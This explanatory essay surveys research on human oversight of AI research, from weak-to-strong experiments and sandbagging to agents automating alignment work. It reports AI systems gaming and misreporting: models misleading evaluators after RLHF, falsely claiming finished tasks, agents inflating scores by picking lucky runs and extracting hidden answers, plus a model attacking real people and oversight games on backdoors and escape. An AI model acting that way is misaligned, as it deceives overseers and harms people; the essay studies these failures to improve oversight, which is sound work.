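| Rewarded for looking right | Where checkers overlook errors | Sandwiching with ordinary chat assistants, to some extent |
| Misleads on purpose | Where it expects checkers to overlook errors | Debates and consultations in which researchers tell a model to defend a false answer |

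When the students in the original weak-to-strong experiments were wrong, it was mostly because they didn't know the answer or had copied their supervisor's mistakes. They learned to predict labels, such as yes or no, which left them little room to make a wrong answer convincing. The researchers also stopped before training an assistant to score well with the reward model, which would have rewarded it for looking right.

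Sandwiching comes a little closer to this situation, because the participants usually talk to a chat assistant that has learned from human ratings. But other people gave those ratings, mostly on easier material. The dishonest advisers in the debate experiments defended false answers, but only because they were instructed to, and the judges knew that an adviser might be lying.

### Why it matters where the errors fall

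Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims and gets 40 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the 950 ordinary claims, but only 10% of those in the 50 claims that rest on an unfamiliar kind of statistics. If the AI errs only out of ignorance and its errors are spread evenly, 38 fall among the ordinary claims and 2 among the unfamiliar ones, and the reviewer misses about 6. If the AI is misleading the reviewer on purpose, it can put all 40 errors among the unfamiliar claims, and the reviewer misses 36.

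The AI is right 96% of the time in both cases. A researcher who tested the reviewer with the ignorant AI would report that the reviewer catches 86% of errors, but the reviewer catches only 10% when the AI is trying to mislead.

Training can shift an AI's errors towards the kinds its reviewer misses, even if the AI has no plan to mislead. Suppose each round of training removes the errors that the reviewer catches and leaves the rest. The ignorant AI's 40 errors fall to 5.6 after one round and to 2 after the second, while the share that the reviewer catches falls from 86% to 64% and then to 25%. The AI has become much more accurate, but the reviewer now misses most of the remaining errors. If training also rewards the AI for making errors harder to spot, the total might not fall at all.

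Ignorance can also be harmful, because an honest AI that learned from the same papers as its reviewers may make mistakes exactly where they do, as with the assumption shared by the ten papers on scheming. But those mistakes stay the same when the reviewers change how they check, whereas a model that misleads on purpose could adapt to the new checks.

### A student with a second goal

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) added a conflicting goal to weak-to-strong training. A weak model learned to pick the more harmless of two chatbot replies using 4,000 correctly labelled pairs, then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train a stronger student. In one version, the student received an extra reward whenever it favoured the harmful reply. In a more realistic version, it also trained on examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

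The researchers then found the test questions that a student trained only on harmlessness got right and the student with two goals got wrong. Their deception score is the share of these new errors on questions where the strong model knew the answer and the weak model did not. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave it at least 75% confidence after training on correct labels. In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened.

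The score measures where the errors fall, which doesn't establish that the student was deceiving anyone. If only the strong model knew the answers to 30% of the questions that could go wrong, even random errors would give a score of about 0.3. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found that, as students became stronger, the score grew faster than the share of such questions. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

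At least part of the result has a simpler explanation: errors can collect in the weak model's blind spots because its labels there are too uncertain to outweigh the other goal. Suppose the weak model gives the harmless reply a 60% chance of being better, and the student currently favours the harmful one. With the weight the researchers used, the extra reward for the other goal lowers the student's target from 60% to 60/1.5, or 40%, so the student stays on the harmful side. If the weak model had given the harmless reply 90%, the target would be 60%, and training would push the student back to the harmless side. The turning point is a label of 75%, which is also the researchers' cut-off for whether the weak model knows the answer.

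This can't fully explain the pattern, which also appeared when the student learned only which reply the weak model preferred, without its confidence, and persisted when the researchers kept only labels that were both correct and confident. But a student trained only on confident labels gets no guidance on questions where its supervisor has low confidence, so a second goal might still determine its answers there. Osooli and colleagues' blind-spot measure leaves the same doubt about motive.

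For a supervisor, though, where the errors occur may matter more than the model's motive. Real training nearly always combines several goals, and these experiments suggest that when a model compromises between goals, the resulting errors can occur where the supervisor is least able to see them. Putting an intermediate model between the supervisor and the student lowered the deception scores somewhat, which is modest evidence for bootstrapping.

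### Training for human approval

RLHF could teach a student to give answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with QuALITY story questions and programming problems. People judged answers that a model gave before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong answers.

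On the story questions, this rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general chatbot preferences. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. People who judged the programs mostly relied on a few simple tests they wrote themselves, and the trained model produced tangled code that passed them. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator could easily see that it was wrong.

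Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and their findings make these results much less convincing. The reward models for the story questions weren't given the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding good. The model being trained was given so little of each story that it lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When the critics repeated the training, their model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

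The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problems cut short. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this study provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF encourages misleading behaviour.

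A grader that can't see the story is a fair stand-in for a person judging research beyond their ability. But in the original experiment the student couldn't see the story either, so it could learn little besides how to sound right. In the repaired version, both could see it. Neither experiment paired a student that had read the story with a grader that hadn't, which is the combination that would matter most for superhuman research. That test would show whether a model that can give the right answer still learns to give the persuasive one.

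Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this kind of detector had almost perfectly separated flawed programs from sound ones from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On programs from the model trained with RLHF, it did about as well as guessing. The experiment's flaws make this result hard to generalise, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that catches a student built to mislead will also catch one that learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

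### A student that holds back

A model can also mislead its supervisor by doing worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be a direct problem for weak-to-strong training, which aims to bring out abilities the supervisor lacks. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A supervisor who detects sandbagging still has to get the model to use the ability it is hiding.

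Whether weak labels can train a model to stop hiding what it knows probably depends on how it hides it. For example, a supervisor might answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while a student model knows every answer but deliberately gets a random 30% wrong. The student would then agree with the supervisor on 58% of the questions: 49% where both are right and 9% where both are wrong. If it always told the truth, it would agree on 70%. Training on the supervisor's labels would therefore push the student towards the truth, even though 30% of the labels are wrong.

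A student that hides its ability by making the same mistakes as its supervisor would agree with 100% of the supervisor's labels. Training would have nothing to correct, and PGR would be 0, the same as for a student that knew no more than its supervisor. In an experiment, researchers could tell the two apart by training a copy on ground truth, which penalises every deliberate mistake. They couldn't do this on work that nobody can check, so they might wrongly conclude that the model had no further ability to bring out.

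In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train a model to hide a skill, then train one copy on weak labels, one on correct labels, and one on correct labels with random errors added. They would also need to vary how the model hides the skill, because success with a model that fails at random would be little evidence of success with one that has learned to imitate its supervisor.

### When the stronger model plays to win

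Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well models can mislead an overseer when instructed to. They had language models play four games as both overseer and opponent, and rated each model's skill in the two roles separately. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using scores from a website where people compare chatbots. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model 400 points ahead of another should win about ten out of eleven comparisons.

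They used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next checker. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 80% of the time would work only 51% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
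| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further when the model under oversight is stronger. Even debate, the best of the four, fails almost half the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters won no more often. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the opponent more than the overseer, mainly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of less capable models.

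The success rates are estimates from simplified games. Engels and colleagues point out that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out, that real attacks on software are subtler than the backdoors in their games, and that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. A model prompted to play a saboteur is also still following instructions, so the games measure how well a model can mislead an overseer, not whether it would be inclined to do so unprompted.

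### Do real students stay neutral?

A model that does what its developers intend is hard to tell apart from one that does whatever its grader rewards, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

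The researchers did this with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a snapshot from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions also grew over training in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

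They found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four snapshots and 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferred style over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, though the increase was clear on some tests and mixed on others. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties. Models trained to reward hack were also more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

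These snapshots are not the models that people use, and the absence of safety training may exaggerate the effect. The invented documents could also have favoured the grader in some way the researchers didn't notice, though they took care to balance them and tested the method on models trained to please a known party, which it mostly identified correctly. The study does show that ordinary reinforcement learning on scored tasks can make a strong model less neutral, even if the model didn't start out with hidden aims.

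This matters more for new experiments than for the original ones. The student models used in 2023 were trained mostly to predict text, but if a current model is the student, much of its training may have been based on grades of its outputs.

Models now also suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

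A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it, so Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity to try to measure how often noticing a test changed its behavior. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this seemed to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

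Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. During a security test by AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So researchers can't simply assume that a test shows the model's best behaviour and allow for somewhat worse behaviour in real use.

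These experiments are less useful for predicting how well supervision will work on superhuman research if the stronger model may be misleading its supervisor. Suppose a model tells the truth when a question seems to have a known answer, and otherwise says whatever a reviewer would find convincing. Non-experts would do well in a sandwiching experiment with exam questions because the model would be honest, but the same people using the same method would do badly on research that nobody can check. Adding more exam questions would make the experiment's result more precise but wouldn't improve the prediction, because they would all seem to have known answers.

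### What an easy test can still show

Defenders of these experiments can reply that a method that fails with a cooperative model is unlikely to work with one that resists. For example, ordinary weak-to-strong training closed only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak and strong models in ChatGPT reward modelling, with no sign that the strong model was misleading anyone.

This is a good argument for running easy tests first. Suppose that 4 out of 20 methods would work on a misleading model, that all 4 pass the easy test, and that 8 of the other 16 pass as well. The test saves researchers from wasting time on the 8 methods that fail. A method that passes has a 33% chance of working, up from 20% before the test, which helps researchers decide what to study next but is far too low to rely on.

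The argument applies to some methods better than others. When AI debaters argued over the story questions, for example, debate beat a single adviser only once the models were persuasive enough. A method designed for conflict may show its advantage only against a capable opponent, so discarding it after an easy test could be a mistake.

Some methods pass the easy test, where the student isn't trying to mislead, because they rely on the student's judgment. For example, the confidence loss reinforces the student's confident answers even when they are wrong. If the student is only ignorant, this sometimes does harm, but the method helps on average. A student that misleads on purpose would choose which claims to be confident about, and the training would reward it for standing by them.

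## Is grading short answers like judging research?

Grading short answers is practice for only part of a research supervisor's job. In most weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments, each question has one correct label, and researchers count how many answers match it. Someone supervising AI research also has to judge whether a question was worth asking, whether a measurement captures what it is meant to, and how much a set of related studies establishes. Experienced researchers often disagree on these judgments, which makes it hard to build a realistic experiment with an answer key.

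### From a label to a conclusion

An AI agent might report that a new training method cut a model's rate of lying on an honesty test from 12% to 3%. A reviewer can rerun the test and check the arithmetic, and both checks have definite answers, like exam questions. Judging whether the test measures honesty is harder. The model may have learned to recognise the test, or it may now lie in ways the test doesn't cover. The reviewer has no list of the model's real lies to compare with the results.

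Researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about what the powerful model would do. Bowkis and colleagues count this judgment among the most important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

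Training an agent on an easier task doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the known results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. But the agent would learn only how models behave on those tests. Even if the tests are poor, its accurate predictions would count as a success in any experiment scored on them.

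There is still a good case for testing supervision on short answers, because many judgements in research are short too, such as whether a quotation is real or whether two groups in an experiment were comparable. A supervisor who can't make these judgements reliably with a model's help has little chance with larger ones. Scalable oversight methods are also designed to break large judgements into small ones. In a debate about a research paper, for example, a person might need to check only the one step the conclusion depends on.

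Some of the small judgements will be fuzzy too. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up the work helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't think it is settled how often this is true in alignment research. Someone also has to combine the answers. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another.

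### Why people judge some science well

Carlsmith is more optimistic about much of this work. He divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" research, which includes much work on making AI more capable, mainly by whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, experiments and formal proofs can't settle most questions, so people have to rely on thinking about them.

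Carlsmith classes a lot of empirical alignment research as normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. They have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields, and some alignment research is conceptual. He proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to test oversight methods, study how training generalises and look for scheming. This would make the conceptual work easier to automate safely. In his classification, weak-to-strong experiments are close to number-go-up research, because researchers mostly ask whether performance gap recovered (PGR) rose.

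Bowkis and colleagues give a different explanation for the success of normal science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. On this account, physics progressed because later work kept correcting mistaken judgements, not because reviewers rarely made them. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the decisive test of a claim that a powerful model is safe may be to deploy the model, which could be catastrophic if the claim is false.

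Carlsmith's optimism is most persuasive for single experiments on models that researchers can observe and test again. If one team reports that a method reduces cheating in a small model, another team can repeat the experiment. But researchers cannot safely use repeated tests to settle whether the result holds for a more capable model. An assessment could therefore rest entirely on normal science and still depend on a judgement that people make badly.

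Supervisors can get plenty of practice with current models on errors that are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. Any claim to have completed an impossible task must be false, but few research questions let a supervisor rule out an answer in advance.

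Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields having similar trouble evaluating AI's work, because this gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. But he thinks mistakes in other fields may matter less, and the solutions may arrive after AI has become dangerously capable.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of conceptual reasoning, the kind used in philosophy and AI futurism. One of them, LMCA, relies on experts' ratings of arguments because no correct answers are available. Such a benchmark can test whether a model reasons in ways that experts approve of, but it scores the model against the judgements that Carlsmith considers least reliable.

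### How much do ten papers prove?

If the ten papers on scheming were independent, they would cut its probability to about 0.1%. But they share a framework that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the probability stays at 50%. Including that chance raises the overall probability to about 10%. Ten more papers within the same framework would lower the 0.1% to about one in a million but leave the overall probability at about 10%. If a single study of the framework itself reduced the chance that it is wrong from 20% to 5%, the overall probability would fall to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%. A supervisor who accepts or rejects papers one at a time has no reason to ask for that study, and an experiment that scores each verdict separately would not penalise the supervisor for failing to ask.

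Some dependencies are harder to find than a shared framework. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. Suppose three papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and any two are both wrong 1% of the time, as often as independent papers would be. If all three were independent, they would all be wrong 0.1% of the time. But if the third is wrong whenever any two are, all three are wrong 1% of the time, ten times as often, and a reviewer who compared the papers in pairs would find nothing unusual.

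The dependencies can also change suddenly. A group of papers might all assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do this, their conclusions could all fail at once, however well they held up before.

Safety tests already overlap a great deal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A model that scores well on all eight has therefore passed closer to three separate tests than eight. The researchers could measure this overlap because they had results from many models on the same tests, which ten papers about one unreleased model do not provide.

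Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw networks that record how one claim depends on others, and Bowkis and colleagues think such networks could help. But people can only draw the dependencies they know about. An AI could instead choose a few key papers for people to study closely. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but the reviewers would have to trust the AI's choice.

### What a proof checker can take over

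Mathematics shows how people can supervise work without following the argument. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was 17.4 million lines long, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. At one line per second without a break, reading the first version would take about 200 days and the second about 21 hours.

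The checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the step, or whether readers find it intuitive. People still have to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but this takes far less reading than the proof. Bowkis and colleagues see arguments that people can't follow as a danger in alignment research, but such arguments are much less of a problem here.

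No checker of this kind can certify that a new model is not scheming. Researchers have no agreed way to state that claim formally, and their evidence is mostly observations of how models behave, which don't follow from axioms. They could write a formal argument that the model is probably safe if the tests measure honesty and the framework behind them is correct. For the ten papers, a checker might approve every step of such an argument, because the mistake would be in the assumption that the framework is correct, which the checker would take as given.

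Formal checking can still help with parts of the work, such as proving that a program meets its specification or that a statistical formula is correct. Reviewers would then have more time to examine the assumptions. The remaining work would also be less like a short question with a known answer, because a checker can take over those questions most easily.

### Do experts agree about what is worth doing?

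Without a checker, researchers can use expert judgement as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that no existing test covers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each set of three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

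At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, little better than chance. Several steps raised the figure:

| Judgements included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Also at least two points between the scores, same question | 83% |
| Final benchmark of 92 pairs, mostly from different questions | 77% |

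Even after discussion, agreement stayed close to chance on judgements the raters were less sure of. The 83% comes from only 18 of the original 58 pairs, because Baig and colleagues required a two-point gap. To get more pairs, they added proposals written for different questions. Often no single researcher had rated both proposals in such a pair, so they estimated agreement by comparing scores from different people.

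The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and none of the others scored higher than chance could explain. Baig and colleagues note that the others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score was uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

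Part of the failure arose because models comparing two proposals for the same question tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told raters not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points.

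The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. A reader also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which was too little to form a considered opinion.

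For human supervision, the disagreements between researchers matter more than the models' scores. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. A conversation can correct a misreading, but different expectations may persist until someone does the research.

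Researchers can also agree without being accurate. If two researchers are each right 87% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree about 77% of the time. But they would agree just as often if each were right only 13% of the time. A field with a mistaken idea of good research could therefore produce very consistent labels. A model that does well on this benchmark could replace some of the feedback that researchers give each other, but its score wouldn't show whether that feedback is any good.

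Models do much better when the work has a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts AI research problems with numerical scores. The participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

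Jaffe and Sherburn designed these problems to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. They still had an AI auditor check every run for cheating, and they confirmed by hand the cases it flagged. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. Their study measures outcomes, while Baig and colleagues measure agreement with people, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, an AI that is very good at improving a given score could give a supervisor many successful experiments but little help in deciding which ones matter.

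### Rehearsals closer to research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of research tasks with known answers. The first is work that experts in a field can judge easily but non-experts can't, which would extend sandwiching from exam questions to research. The second is finished research that is more recent than the AI's training data, so people know how it turned out but the AI doesn't.

The first source requires experts who agree. Safety researchers' low initial agreement suggests that proposals in their own field would be a poor choice. Keeping only the pairs with a clear winner makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the close decisions that supervisors find hard. An older field, such as statistics, might work better. Statisticians could score a trial in which biologists use AI to look for faulty analyses in medical papers, if the statisticians reliably agree on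 which analyses are faulty.

Such experiments take a lot of time compared with exam questions. Based on Baig and colleagues' schedule, their ten researchers spent about 90 hours reading and discussing proposals to produce 92 usable pairs. Reducing the uncertainty in a model's score from ten points to three would take about 1,000 pairs. Researchers who want to compare several oversight methods therefore have a practical reason to begin with short answers.

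An experiment could give non-experts a research problem that has since been solved and let AI agents help them. Researchers would vary how the team divides and reviews the work, then measure which arrangement most often reproduces the correct result. Alternatively, an agent could receive the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a finished project and continue from there. Older models would make more finished projects available, because their training data ends earlier, but they are also less capable. The experiment would also cover only questions that people have settled, so it would leave out errors that nobody has yet found.

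*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later papers to test how well groups of AI agents anticipate which earlier work researchers will build on and which problems and methods they will choose. Matching those choices doesn't prove an idea is good, and a field can overlook valuable directions. Experts therefore compared AI proposals that matched no later paper with human papers the agents had not anticipated, without knowing which were which. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The study tests the agents' own judgement rather than a non-expert's ability to supervise them.

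It can also be hard to establish what a model has already seen. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested models on recent safety papers and reported that some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had memorised one of them. A reader objected that the supposedly memorised paper came out in December 2025, two months after Haiku 4.5 was released.

Other proposals from Bowkis and colleagues deal with large bodies of evidence. In one, an agent condenses many papers into a few new studies that people have time to read. It scores well if a second agent, given only the new studies, can predict the conclusions of the original papers. This would reduce the volume of work, but an agent could score well by reproducing a mistake that all the papers share.

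They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast events that depend on one another. For example, five suppliers might each have a 10% chance of missing a deadline. A forecaster who treats them as independent would put the chance that all five miss it at 1 in 100,000. But if all five ship through the same port, one strike could delay them all, and the true chance might be several per cent. Researchers can score such forecasts once the outcomes are known, without agreeing on what counts as good judgement.

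In another proposal, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could adapt this to practice for the ten-paper problem. They would build the same false assumption into all ten papers, then ask non-experts to judge each paper and estimate the probability that the overall conclusion is true. A non-expert who found several minor errors could still score poorly for trusting the conclusion.

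## What happened when people supervised AI agents doing weak-to-strong research?

The AI agents scored far higher than the researchers who had tried the same problem, but they also found ways to raise their scores without solving it, none of which their supervisors had foreseen. The main account is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026. It describes the closest existing case of people overseeing automated alignment research. In the study, a small model supervises a larger one, as in earlier weak-to-strong experiments, while people supervise the AI agents that are looking for better ways for the small model to do so.

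### Nine agents and a scorer

Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in an isolated workspace, and the agents shared findings on a forum. They sent their students' answers to a remote scorer, which held the correct labels and returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

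Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods. One method trained the student only on the supervisor's most confident labels, and another trained it to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

This comparison favours the agents in several ways. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The authors were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could start from the authors' code and invent new methods. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and keep the best score, so luck may explain some of the 0.97. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23, especially since the best method also did well on a different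 task.

The people helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human PGR. More detailed guidance seemed to make things worse. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could try a small experiment first. Cotra hoped for this sort of practical know-how, but it concerns managing AI researchers more than checking their work.

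### How one successful method works

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust the weak supervisor on each question:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in the opposite order, and record how strongly the model favours one of them.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of question. The clues are the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
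3. Combine the strong model's preference with the supervisor's label, giving the label more weight where the supervisor seems reliable.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities. Use its predictions to improve the estimates from the second step, recalculate the probabilities, and go round once more.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better (odds of 4 to 1), but the supervisor prefers reply B. If the supervisor is right on 60% of such questions, its label divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and A still has a 73% chance. If the supervisor is right on 90%, the label divides the odds by 9, and A's chance falls to 31%.

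The agents' method resembles Somerstep and colleagues' idealised procedure for reversing a supervisor's distortions, but it has no correct answers to learn from, so it assesses the supervisor largely by comparing it with the strong model. If both models favour long replies for no good reason, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

Wen and colleagues call some of the other ideas alien. Their example is a method that trains the strong model only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the model's internal representations, for instance because similar examples have the same label. It reached 0.75. A person might not have tried it, but earlier theory gave a reason to expect something like it to work. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan had proved that correctly labelled neighbours can keep a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes.

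### Gains that were not real

The researchers had tried to make cheating difficult. Besides the chat task, they prepared two others, in which the student judged whether solutions to math and programming problems were correct. They balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not reveal the answer. They also collected programs from several language models, so that one model's style would be less of a clue.

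The agents found other clues to the correct answers. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the weak supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On the programming task, agents worked out which programs probably came from the same model and which of these groups were more often right. They also ran the programs against tests.

Other false gains came from the scoring. Some agents trained the same method many times from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. If each run has a 5% chance of scoring at least three points too high, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 runs will. An agent that submits only that run will appear to have made progress. Agents also used the scorer's feedback to work out some of the hidden answers.

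None of the researchers had predicted any of this, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They also ran the main search only on the chat task, because the agents had too many ways to do the other two tasks without using the weak supervisor or the student's knowledge.

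Running a program to see whether it works is normally good practice, but here it counted as cheating. The weak supervisor stands for people who have no such test, so a method that depends on one would be useless to them. A supervisor who had only a list of forbidden actions could easily have missed this, because catching it required remembering what the score was meant to measure.

A common check for shortcuts, testing a method on data that differ from the training data, also failed. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming tasks still did well on test problems that Wen and colleagues had chosen to be different, presumably because those problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

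### Would the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to the mathematics and programming tasks, allowing themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on programming. It relied on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

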